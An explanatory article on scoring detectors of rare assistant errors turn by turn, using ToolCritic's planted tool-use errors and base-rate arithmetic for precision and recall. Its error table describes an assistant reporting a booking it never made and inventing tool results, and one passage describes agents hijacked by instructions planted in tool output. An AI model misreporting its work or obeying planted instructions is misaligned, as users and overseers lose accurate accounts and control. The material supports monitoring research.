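# Scoring detectors of rare errors in long conversations: turn-by-turn evaluation and the effect of base rates

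## Detectors, turns and the four outcomes of a check

A detector of assistant errors is a program that reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and raises an alarm when the assistant has made a mistake. The mistake may be a false statement, a misread request or the misuse of a tool, which is an outside program that the assistant can run for the user, such as a timetable search or a ticket shop. Some detectors are fixed rules, and others are language models trained for the job. Researchers test a detector by running it on conversations in which they have already marked the mistakes and comparing its alarms with the marks. Most replies from a working assistant contain no mistake, and when mistakes are rare, the same detector can look excellent or useless depending on what the researchers count.

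### Why the check comes after every reply

A mistake in a conversation tends to affect later turns. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Each further question then narrows a list that no longer includes the right flight. The user notices only when the assistant proposes a flight, perhaps several turns later, and the user's rejection doesn't show which earlier step went wrong. The paper's method, Loci, works backwards from the rejection and estimates the probability that each earlier step ruled out what the user wanted. At the highest error rate in the controlled tests, Loci ranked a faulty step first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best rival method.

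Assistants rarely recover from this kind of problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 language models on six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average when the user gave the request over several turns instead of all at once, and models that went wrong did not recover.

This makes it appealing to check each reply as it appears. In *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the assistant drafts a reply and a detector checks it for tool errors. If the detector finds one, it sends a written explanation to the assistant, which revises the draft once, and the user sees only the revision. This requires one extra model run per turn, plus a second run of the assistant after each alarm.

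Even ToolCritic's check comes too late for some mistakes, because the draft it reads already contains the result of any tool the assistant ran. That does no harm if the tool was a search but may cost money if it was a purchase. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the check before the tool runs. Its guard lets the call pass, blocks it, or sends it back with a correction, such as a note that a required detail is missing. If the assistant runs out of retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

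### One bus booking, turn by turn

A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply to it, including any tool call. Hamad and colleagues give a nine-turn example from the Schema-Guided Dialogue collection, which *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) describes as over 18,000 task-oriented conversations in 17 domains. The user wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle. The assistant's search tool requires the departure point, the destination and the date. In the original, the assistant asks for the date at turn 2 and searches at turn 3.

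Hamad and colleagues then insert an error. They move the search earlier, to turn 2, when the user has named the two cities but no date, and the assistant fills in 12 March without being told. They call this mistake a premature invocation. They end the altered conversation there, but we will assume it continues to its ninth turn much as the original did.

| After turn | What the newest turn adds to the text the detector reads | Newest reply |
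|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for a bus seat; a question about the two cities | Correct |
| 2 | The two cities; a search for 12 March and an offer of the 6:40 bus at $29 | Error |
| 3 | The date (the 12th) and the number of tickets; a search and the same offer | Correct |
| 4 | A request for alternatives; the 8:10 bus at $31 | Correct |
| 5 | A question about stations; the names of both | Correct |
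| 6 | A request for more options; the 8:30 bus at $26 | Correct |
| 7 | A request to reserve; a summary for the user to confirm | Correct |
| 8 | The user's confirmation; the purchase | Correct |
| 9 | Thanks and a goodbye | Correct |

A prefix is the conversation up to and including a given turn. If each turn k consists of a user message uₖ and a reply aₖ, the prefix after turn k is the sequence (u₁, a₁), (u₂, a₂), …, (uₖ, aₖ), so a conversation of nine turns has nine prefixes. Umair and de Ruiter (2026), in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, apply the same idea to recorded speech. They cut each recording after every word and label each prefix by whether a listener could reasonably start speaking at that point, which produces 5,195 test items from 55 recordings.

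The right-hand column of the table follows ToolCritic's instructions, which cover only the assistant's final response. The correct verdict after turn 3 is therefore "no error", even though the text still contains the mistake from turn 2. If the detector instead had to judge whether the assistant had made an error anywhere so far, every prefix from the second onwards would be bad, making eight of the nine items bad instead of one. Everything below uses ToolCritic's convention.

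### Counting hits and misses

Each check has one of four outcomes. An alarm on a reply with an error is a true positive, and an alarm on a correct reply is a false positive, or false alarm. If the detector raises no alarm, the outcome is a false negative when the reply has an error and a true negative when the reply is correct. Suppose a detector raises two alarms during the bus booking, one at turn 2 and one at turn 6, where the assistant has done nothing wrong.

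| | Reply contains an error | Reply is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 1 true positive (turn 2) | 1 false positive (turn 6) |
| **No alarm** | 0 false negatives | 7 true negatives |

Four ratios come out of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the bus booking |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that point at a real error | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Recall | Share of real errors that raise an alarm | 1 of 1, or 100% |
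| False positive rate | Share of error-free items that raise an alarm | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| Base rate | Share of all items that contain an error | 1 of 9, or 11% |

The base rate, which medical writers call prevalence, depends on the test set and not on the detector. Umair and de Ruiter report a base rate of 16.2%, or 842 positive prefixes out of 5,195.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. The false positive rate is the share of correct replies that trigger an alarm, and correct replies usually far outnumber alarms. Naik and colleagues report that their guard recovered 19.9% of failures at a false positive rate of 0.5%. That is a good result, but an operator can't work out from the 0.5% alone what share of the guard's interventions were justified.

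Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks a threshold, the score at which an alarm goes off. The example here is an imaginary test of 1,000 turns, 10 of them with errors, with one detector at three thresholds. The last row is a "detector" that never raises an alarm.

| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
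|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 8.3% | 90% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 970 | 28.6% | 80% | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 986 | 60.0% | 60% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| Never alarms | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | none | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |

A higher threshold can only remove alarms, so recall falls or stays the same, as explained in Google's machine learning course. Precision usually rises, but it can fall because the removed alarms may be correct ones. A precision or recall figure without its threshold describes one row of such a table. Researchers normally choose the threshold on separate data before the test, but their criteria differ. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, choose the threshold with the highest accuracy. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set a limit on the share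 of healthy items that may set off an alarm, for example 5%, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it.

### The accuracy trap

Accuracy, the last column, is the share of all verdicts, both alarms and silences, that are right. With 1 error in 100 turns, a detector that never raises an alarm has 99% accuracy and zero recall. In the table, it is more accurate than the detector at threshold 0.5, which catches eight errors out of ten, and comes within 0.2 percentage points of the detector at threshold 0.8, which catches six out of ten.

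In 1884, Lieutenant John Finley of the Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, and claimed to be right between 95.6% and 98.6% of the time, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. But tornadoes are so rare that forecasting "no tornadoes" all 2,803 times would also have been right nearly every time. Critics exposed this flaw in his measure within six months, according to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996). Finley's forecasts did show real skill, though much less than "over 95% correct" suggests. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, reports a 36% improvement over random chance.

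Accuracy can still be misleading when errors are rare. De Negri and colleagues study language models that occasionally get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. Only a few percent of responses do this, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would be highly accurate. Google advises avoiding accuracy altogether for imbalanced data.

### Three choices behind every score

Accuracy is less misleading when half the items are bad, because a detector that never flags anything then scores only 50%. In the experiment in *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), half of the online discussions end in a personal attack and half stay civil. De Negri and colleagues do not rebalance their classes, and only a few percent of their items are bad. Precision measured on one of these mixes is a poor guide to precision on the other, even for the same detector.

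The unit of counting matters as much as the mix. Suppose that in a second bus booking, also of nine turns, the assistant makes no errors and the detector raises one false alarm. The false positive rate is 1 in 9 by turns but 1 in 1 by dialogues, because this is the only clean dialogue in the test. Kim and colleagues count by conversation, so one alarm anywhere in a civil discussion makes the whole discussion a false positive, and the comments on which the model correctly raised no alarm are not counted separately. A reported false positive rate of 11% is therefore incomplete unless it specifies turns or dialogues.

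A detector's score can also depend on how much of the conversation it may read. After turn 2 of the flawed booking, it has two cities and a search for a date that the user never gave. A detector given the finished dialogue can also read turn 3, where the user asks for the 12th, the same date the assistant had filled in. (The dates match because Hamad and colleagues made the error by copying the later search.) The early search then looks like a lucky guess, and a lenient judge might let it go. In another version that they print, the assistant searches for 15 March, and a later request for the 12th would make the error more obvious. A detector that has to act at turn 2 can't use later turns, which can either hide a mistake or reveal it. The length of the conversation can also leak information. Tran and colleagues note that some earlier evaluations assumed knowledge of how long a conversation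 would last and others did not, which made their scores hard to compare.

### Detection and forecasting

At turn 2 of the bus booking the error has already occurred, and the detector has to flag it. Forecasting instead means estimating, from the conversation so far, whether something will go wrong later. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) made this distinction for online discussions in *Trouble on the Horizon*. Most earlier systems looked for abusive comments that had already been posted, whereas a moderator would like to know beforehand that a discussion is heading towards abuse. Tran and colleagues write the forecast as a probability, P(event | conversation up to time t), which the model updates after every new comment and compares with a threshold.

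A false alarm means something different for a detector than for a forecaster, although both read prefixes and sometimes raise an alarm. A detector that flags a correct reply has misjudged text that is already there. A forecaster can interpret a heated exchange correctly, flag it, and still be wrong because the participants calm down. Kim and colleagues found that after 61% of a leading model's alarms, the model's own estimate of the tension fell with the next comment. Nine volunteers who did the same task had a false positive rate of 15.6% in their second round, against 36.2% for the model on the same conversations. The volunteers were more willing to wait, which also lowered their recall.

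De Negri and colleagues divide the work further into three tasks: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before the onset, the point at which a failure begins. Only a warning leaves time to prevent the failure entirely. By that standard, ToolCritic detects failures but does not warn of them, because its alarm comes after the assistant has written the faulty reply. The alarm is still early enough for the user, who has not yet seen the draft.

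The labels also differ. A person who knows what the search tool requires can mark turn 2 of the bus booking as wrong and turn 3 as right. Tran and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to label forecasts this way, because someone would have to judge at every comment whether the discussion was already heading for an attack. Their data therefore have one label per conversation, however many forecasts the model makes.

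## How roll-out scoring works

Roll-out scoring turns a dialogue of K turns into K test items, one per prefix, and the detector gives a separate verdict on each. Hamad and colleagues tested ToolCritic this way on dialogues in which they had planted the errors, so they knew which turn was wrong.

### Planting one error per dialogue

The source data is Schema-Guided Dialogue, the collection that contains the bus booking. Rastogi and Khaitan (2019) explain in *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants* that a simulator with two agents, one playing the user and one the assistant, generates an outline of each conversation. Templates turn the outline into sentences, and crowd workers reword them to sound natural. Hamad and colleagues treat the tool use in these dialogues as correct.

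They distinguish eight kinds of mistake that an assistant can make with a tool. An "argument" here is a detail that the assistant passes to the tool, such as a date.

| Error type | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool prediction | Calls the wrong tool | Searches for flights when the user wants a bus |
| Premature invocation | Calls a tool before the user has given the necessary details | Searches before the user has named a date |
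| Required arguments | Gets a required detail wrong | Searches from Tacoma when the user leaves from Vancouver |
| Optional arguments | Omits, adds or gets wrong an optional detail | Asks for direct buses only, though the user didn't |
| Non-invocation confirmation | Claims to have done something without calling the tool | Reports a booking that it never made |
| Non-invocation hesitation | Has all the details but doesn't call the tool | Asks about hotels when it could search for buses |
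| Non-invocation hallucination | Invents information that a tool would have supplied | Makes up three departures |
| Observation reasoning | Calls the right tool but contradicts the result | Reports a failed booking after the tool has confirmed it |

Hamad and colleagues wrote five to seven examples of each error type by hand. They gave these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, together with a clean dialogue, and told it to insert one error. In early trials the model put too many errors in the first few turns, so the researchers picked a suitable turn at random and told the model to use that one. The model returned the altered turn and an explanation of the error. The researchers kept everything before the altered turn and discarded everything after it. They made 300 dialogues for each error type, or 2,400 in total.

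They checked quality by reading ten dialogues of each type. If more than one did not fit the definition, they changed the instructions and regenerated the batch. They conclude that no more than 10% of the labels are wrong, but ten dialogues are too few to establish that, because a batch with 20% bad dialogues would still pass about 38% of the time. Bad labels also distort the score. If a reply labeled "faulty" is actually fine, a detector's correct decision to raise no alarm is scored as a false negative.

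### The procedure, step by step

1. Start with a clean dialogue of N turns, (u₁, a₁), …, (u_N, a_N).
2. To make an error dialogue, choose a turn k, replace the reply aₖ with a faulty one and delete every turn after k. The dialogue now has K = k turns. A clean dialogue keeps all its turns, so K = N.
3. For each j from 1 to K, make one test item out of the first j turns.
4. Label every item "no error", except the last item of an error dialogue. Label that one with its error type.
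5. Run the detector on each item, pool the items from all dialogues, and compute precision and recall.

The procedure cuts the flawed bus booking after the premature search at turn 2, leaving two turns that produce two items. The item with turn 1 alone has the label "no error", and the item with turns 1 and 2 has the label "premature invocation". The clean original has nine turns and produces nine items, all labeled "no error". A test made of these two dialogues would have 11 items, one of them positive, for a base rate of 9.1%.

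*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) applies the same idea to solutions of physics problems. A judge model receives the solution only up to the current step and decides whether that step introduces the first real error.

### Balanced training and unbalanced testing

Hamad and colleagues trained the detector on equal numbers of error and clean dialogues, drawn from 2,400 of each. They took one training example from each dialogue instead of rolling it out. For error dialogues, they used the whole shortened conversation, ending in the faulty reply, and for clean dialogues they used a randomly chosen part.

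Training on equal numbers of clean and faulty examples keeps the model from falling into the accuracy trap. Cutting the conversations at random points allows the detector to run at any point, not just on complete conversations. Without the random cuts, clean examples would also typically end with a goodbye and faulty ones in the middle of a task, so the model could learn to tell them apart by their endings.

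The same balance would make a test too easy, because false alarms can only occur on error-free items and a balanced test has few of those for each error. Hamad and colleagues rolled out the test dialogues so that most items would be error-free, as they expect in real use.

The dataset sizes that Hamad and colleagues report are not quite consistent. They describe a split of 70% for training, 15% for evaluation during development and 15% for the final test. But 70% of the 4,800 dialogues is 3,360, and they report 3,600 training dialogues (75%), including 225 of each error type. The 3,600 figure is probably right, because they also describe a tenth of the training data as 22 examples per error type, and a 70% split would give 21. The final test had 720 dialogues if its share was 15%, or 600 if the evaluation and test sets divided the remaining 1,200 equally.

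### Results on the planted errors

The detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. On the rolled-out test, its recall was about 90% and its precision about 80%.

"Non-invocation hesitation" accounted for the most false alarms. Hamad and colleagues leave the cause to further analysis, but the bus booking suggests one. At turn 7 the user asks the assistant to reserve a seat. The assistant already has every detail the purchase tool requires, but it first asks the user to confirm the trip. The collection treats this as good behaviour, and it is sensible before spending someone's money. But it also comes close to the definition of hesitation, which is delaying a tool call despite having all the information.

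Hamad and colleagues also trained the detector on 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the training data. Recall had nearly levelled off with the full set, but precision still had room to improve, so more examples might reduce the false alarms further.

With only a tenth of the data, the results varied widely by error type. The detector did well on false confirmations, invented information and misread results. It classified about half of the wrong-tool and hesitation errors correctly, and did worst on premature calls and the two kinds of argument error. Hamad and colleagues suggest that the easy types may contain giveaway patterns, possibly because of how they generated the errors. If so, part of the 90% recall comes from the detector recognising how Claude writes mistakes.

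### The base rate that the procedure creates

Every error dialogue contributes exactly one positive item, however long it is. Suppose a test has E error dialogues with an average of t turns after the cut, and C clean dialogues with an average of n turns. Then

base rate = E / (E × t + C × n).

If there are as many error dialogues as clean ones, the base rate simplifies to 1 / (t + n), which is the same whether the ToolCritic test had 720 dialogues or 600.

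Suppose there are 360 error dialogues and 360 clean ones, and each clean one has nine turns, like the bus booking. An error placed at random in nine turns falls on turn 5 on average, so we assume five turns for each error dialogue. The error dialogues produce 360 × 5 = 1,800 items and the clean ones 360 × 9 = 3,240, for a total of 5,040. Of these, 360 are positive, a base rate of 7.1%.

The published recall and precision then give the remaining counts. A recall of 90% means 324 hits. If those are 80% of all alarms, there were 324 / 0.8 = 405 alarms, and 81 of them were false.

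| | Newest reply contains an error | Newest reply is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 324 | 81 | 405 |
| **No alarm** | 36 | 4,599 | 4,635 |
| **Total** | 360 | 4,680 | 5,040 |

The false positive rate is 81 / 4,680, or 1.73% per turn. The detector raises about one false alarm for every 58 correct replies, yet one in five of its alarms is false. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision on a balanced test would have been about 98%.

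The assumed nine turns are close to the real lengths in the collection. *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) gives an average of 20.44 turns for the 16,142 training dialogues. Hugging Face's data card, *Schema-Guided Dialogue*, counts each message from either side as a turn, so the average is about 10.2 turns in the sense used here. *Schema Graph-Guided Prompt for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) gives an average of 14.7 messages, or about 7.35 turns, for a selection of 5,278 training dialogues. Hamad and colleagues do not state the average length of the dialogues they used, but these figures give a plausible range.

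| Average length of clean dialogues | Average position of the error | Base rate | False positive rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.35 turns | 4.2 | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| 9 turns | 5.0 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 10.2 turns | 5.6 | 6.3% | 1.5% |

All three rows assume a random error position, 90% recall and 80% precision. The base rate stays between 6% and 9%, so the worked example does not depend much on the choice of nine turns. This rate follows from the length of the dialogues and the decision to use equal numbers of faulty and clean ones, not from a measurement of how often assistants make mistakes.

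### Long dialogues and wrong error types

Longer dialogues lower the base rate. If the 360 clean dialogues had 18 turns instead of nine, the test would have 8,280 items and a base rate of 4.3%. Precision would fall even if the detector treated each turn as before.

Long dialogues also count for more in the pooled score. A clean dialogue of 20 turns contributes as many items to the false positive rate as five clean dialogues of four turns. If the detector performs poorly on long dialogues, a few of them can produce most of the false alarms. A researcher could instead give each clean dialogue the same total weight in the false positive rate. Applying those weights to recall would be a mistake, because a missed error at turn 2 would then count five times as much as one at turn 10.

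People who predict the outcome of business processes from event logs have the same problem. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017), a review of that field, describes how long cases produce more prefixes than short ones and so bias the trained model towards long cases. A common remedy is to ignore prefixes beyond a certain length, such as 20 events. Another is to keep only prefixes of certain lengths, such as 1, 6, 11 and 16 events.

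Neither remedy suits a rolled-out test of error detection. In the business setting, every prefix of a case has the same label because the label describes how the whole case turned out, but in an error dialogue only the last prefix is positive. Keeping just turns 1, 6 and 11 would delete the only error in the flawed bus booking, which is at turn 2, and a limit on length would delete errors that come late.

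With eight error types, a detector can also raise an alarm at the right turn but name the wrong type. At turn 2 of the bus booking, it might report a wrong required argument, because the assistant filled in a date the user never gave. Hamad and colleagues acknowledge that errors often occur together, and they designed ToolCritic to report only the main one. They do not explain how they scored an alarm that names the wrong type.

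The choice could change the results noticeably. Suppose that 24 of the 324 hits in the worked example had the wrong error type. If any alarm on a faulty reply counts as a hit, recall stays at 90% and precision at 80%. If the type must also be right, only 300 hits remain, and recall falls to 83% and precision to 74%. The lenient count is reasonable if an alarm only stops the assistant. But ToolCritic sends an explanation back to the assistant, and an explanation of the wrong problem may lead to a bad revision.

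### If the dialogue runs on

The test excludes everything after the error. This makes some sense for a detector that reads drafts, because an error it catches may never enter the conversation. But ToolCritic missed about one planted error in ten. In live use, the conversation would continue with the missed error in it, and the detector would have to judge later replies in a kind of conversation that was in neither its training nor its test. It might, for example, raise an alarm at turn 3 because of the search at turn 2. The published score doesn't measure how often that would happen.

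ToolCritic's procedure deletes the turns that could show the effects of a mistake, but other researchers study those effects. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, has one level for errors in the previous round and a harder level for errors that have spread over several rounds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines whether an agent that has gone wrong makes new mistakes, repeats the same action or declares the task finished.

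Keeping those turns is difficult because the original text no longer fits. At turn 3 of the bus booking, the user answers the question "When are you leaving?", which the flawed assistant never asks. Someone has to rewrite the rest of the conversation or let an assistant and a simulated user continue from the error.

The researcher must then decide how to label replies that follow from the mistake. Suppose the user never names a date, the assistant searches for 15 March at turn 2, and no reply mentions a date. At turn 3 the user asks for one ticket and the assistant repeats its offer. The conversation then continues as before, except that at turn 8 the assistant buys a ticket for the 15th. The offers at turns 3, 4 and 6 and the summary at turn 7 all match the search results, but the search was for a date the user hadn't chosen.

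| Rule | Turns with a positive label | Base rate in this dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the dialogue after the error | 2 | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Judge each reply by itself | 2 and 8 | 2 of 9, or 22% |
| Include replies that rely on the error | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 | 6 of 9, or 67% |
| Count any error so far | 2 to 9 | 8 of 9, or 89% |

Turn 8 is positive even when each reply is judged on its own, because the purchase tool requires a date and the user still hasn't given one. Turn 5, where the assistant names the stations, is debatable because the names came from the faulty search but would probably be the same on any date.

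Two recent benchmarks count steps that rely on an earlier error as wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, does this until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, does this when the later step uses the earlier error as an essential premise, and gives that step the same error type as the original mistake.

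Work on mathematical and logical reasoning more often avoids the question. *ProcessBench* (2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 instead of 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. It is debatable whether the later steps are "correct", so the task is only to find the earliest error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the same ambiguity and, like Hamad and colleagues, discards every step after the first mistake.

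The labelling rule has a large effect on the share of positive items in the test. If all 720 dialogues in the worked example ran for nine turns, there would be 6,480 items. With one faulty reply in each error dialogue and each reply judged by itself, 5.6% of the items would be positive. If every turn from the error onward counted as positive, and the error came at turn 5 on average, the share would be 27.8%. In general, the share is the number of turns labelled positive divided by the total number of turns. ToolCritic's version is the special case in which each error dialogue has exactly one positive turn.

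Running on also requires more human judgement, since the planted error no longer determines every label. Even the first mistake can be hard to locate when nobody planted it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two people independently searched each agent run for its first mistake. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake was in. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A third person settled the disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained unresolved.

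## How the base rate changes precision and recall

The worked example has one faulty reply for every 13 correct ones, and ToolCritic's precision of 80% holds only for that ratio. If the assistant made one mistake in a thousand turns, about 95% of ToolCritic's alarms would be false, even if it still flagged the same share of faulty replies and the same share of correct ones.

### The precision formula

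Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, with turns as the items. In a stream of N turns:

1. πN turns contain an error. The detector flags a share R of them, which gives πRN true positives.
2. The other (1 − π)N turns are correct. The detector flags a share F of them, which gives (1 − π)FN false alarms.
3. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of all alarms. N appears in every term and cancels out.

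precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Bayes' theorem converts recall, the probability of an alarm given an error, into precision, the probability of an error given an alarm.

The calculation is easier with odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't. A base rate of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the true positives by the false alarms, instead of by all alarms, gives

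odds that an alarm is right = π / (1 − π) × R / F = odds of an error × R / F.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, prefers this form for judging medical studies because it needs only one multiplication. The likelihood ratio, R/F, is how many times more likely an alarm is on a faulty reply than on a correct one. With a recall of 90% and the false positive rate of 1.73% from the worked example, the ratio is 52. The odds of an error in that test were 1 to 13, so the odds that an alarm is right are 52 to 13, or 4 to 1, which is a precision of 80%.

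### One detector at five base rates

The next table keeps R at 90% and F at 1.73% and changes only the base rate. The counts are per 10,000 turns.

| Base rate | Errors | True positives | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 87 | 98% |
| 7.1% | 714 | 643 | 161 | 80% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 170 | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 171 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 173 | 5% |

In the last four rows, nearly all turns are correct, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. True positives fall from 643 to 9 because there are fewer errors to find, so precision drops.

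The effect of the base rate on precision is hard to see on a balanced test. Precision changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point when the base rate falls from 50% to 49%, but by 17 points when it falls from 2% to 1%. Differences between detectors also look smaller on balanced data. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images, one with a false positive rate 9.4 times as high as the other's. At a base rate of 1%, their precisions are 13% and 57%. By the odds formula, their precisions on a balanced test would be 94% and 99%, and a reader might consider them about equally good.

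Base rates have the same effect on detectors of hijacked AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in text that a tool returns. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector with a recall of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it catches. If 0.1% are attacks, its precision is 0.4%. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that included both positive and negative cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

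### Working backwards from a target

An operator often knows what precision is acceptable and wants to know how good the detector must be. Solving the formula for F, with P as the target precision, gives

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

Suppose the target precision is 80% and one turn in a thousand contains an error. The odds that an alarm is right must be 4 to 1, while the odds that a turn contains an error are 1 to 999, so the likelihood ratio must be 4 × 999 = 3,996. With a recall of 90%, the false-alarm rate F can be at most 0.9 / 3,996, or 0.0225%, which is about 2 false alarms per 10,000 correct turns. The detector in the worked example raises 173, so it would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of 77. At a base rate of 1%, the limit rises to about 23 per 10,000.

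Raising recall is no substitute for lowering the false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising the example detector's recall from 90% to 100% would lift its precision from 4.9% to 5.5%, while halving its false positive rate would lift precision to 9.4%. Recall can rise by only a ninth from 90%, whereas the false positive rate can in principle keep falling.

### From personality tests to computer break-ins

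In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) examined how the value of a test used to help decide on psychological diagnoses and treatments depends on how common a condition is. To be efficient, they argued, a test must lead to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. This was difficult or impossible to check for most published tests, partly because base rates were, in their words, "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed that colleagues treated a sign's sensitivity (recall) as if it were its predictive accuracy (precision).

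By their standard, a detector must give more correct verdicts than deciding by the base rate alone, which for rare errors means never raising an alarm. Each true positive adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one, so the detector meets the standard only if its precision exceeds 50%. The example detector does so when more than 1 turn in 53, or 1.9%, contains an error, so it fails at a base rate of 1%.

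The standard is too strict for many uses because it weights a missed error and a false alarm equally. At a base rate of 1%, someone who reads the 261 flagged replies out of 10,000 finds 90 of the 100 errors. That may be worth the time, even though about two out of three alarms are false.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999; journal version 2000) applies the base-rate argument to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. It illustrates the problem with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

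He then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. If two break-ins occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most test reports, would give the network's one security officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He considers even a 50% share of false alarms too high. He bases this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would have stopped trusting the alarms by the time half of them were false. He had no experiments on security staff. Several of the published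 detectors he reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed.

He acknowledges that the two break-ins a day are an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. With ten times as many break-ins, the 2% in the last row would rise to only 17%.

### Why recall stays the same, and when it moves

Recall is the share of faulty replies that the detector catches, so adding 9,000 correct replies to a test doesn't change it. The false positive rate is calculated only from correct replies. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, therefore treats both rates as independent of the base rate for a fixed model. This also requires a fixed threshold, but in practice the threshold often changes.

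The base rate can change the reported recall if a researcher picks the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The imaginary detector with three thresholds had a recall of 90% at threshold 0.2 and 60% at threshold 0.8. On a balanced test, 0.2 has the highest F1 of the three. At a base rate of 1%, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged replies, and 0.8 has the highest F1. The reported recall falls from 90% to 60%, although the detector gives every reply the same score as before.

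*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an ocean-monitoring service that had to make this kind of change. Its model searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the surface but leave visible bands on it, and experts check the images it flags. About one image in twenty contains such a wave, but half of the training images did. At the default threshold of 0.5, recall was 96.3% but precision was only 19.2%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193 and increased precision to 46.4%, but recall fell to 81.8%.

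Recall can also change because the mix of easy and hard errors differs between the test and real use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of easy errors and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the errors in the test are easy, recall is 90%. If only 40% are easy in real use, recall is 80%, even with the same base rate and threshold. This is a concern for ToolCritic because Hamad and colleagues created equal numbers of all eight error types, and there is no reason to expect an assistant to make them in equal numbers.

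### Correcting a model that expects too many errors

A model trained on balanced data has learned that half of all items are bad. If its scores are probabilities, they are too high for a stream in which errors are rare, and it raises too many alarms. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), give a correction that requires no retraining. For two classes it amounts to

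corrected odds = odds from the score × (real odds of an error / odds of an error in training).

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of faulty and correct replies gives a reply a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is faulty. If 1% of real replies contain errors, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 rather than the 1 to 1 used in training, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. The reply has an 8.3% chance of being faulty, not 90%. Under these conditions, an error is more likely than not only if the original score is above 0.99.

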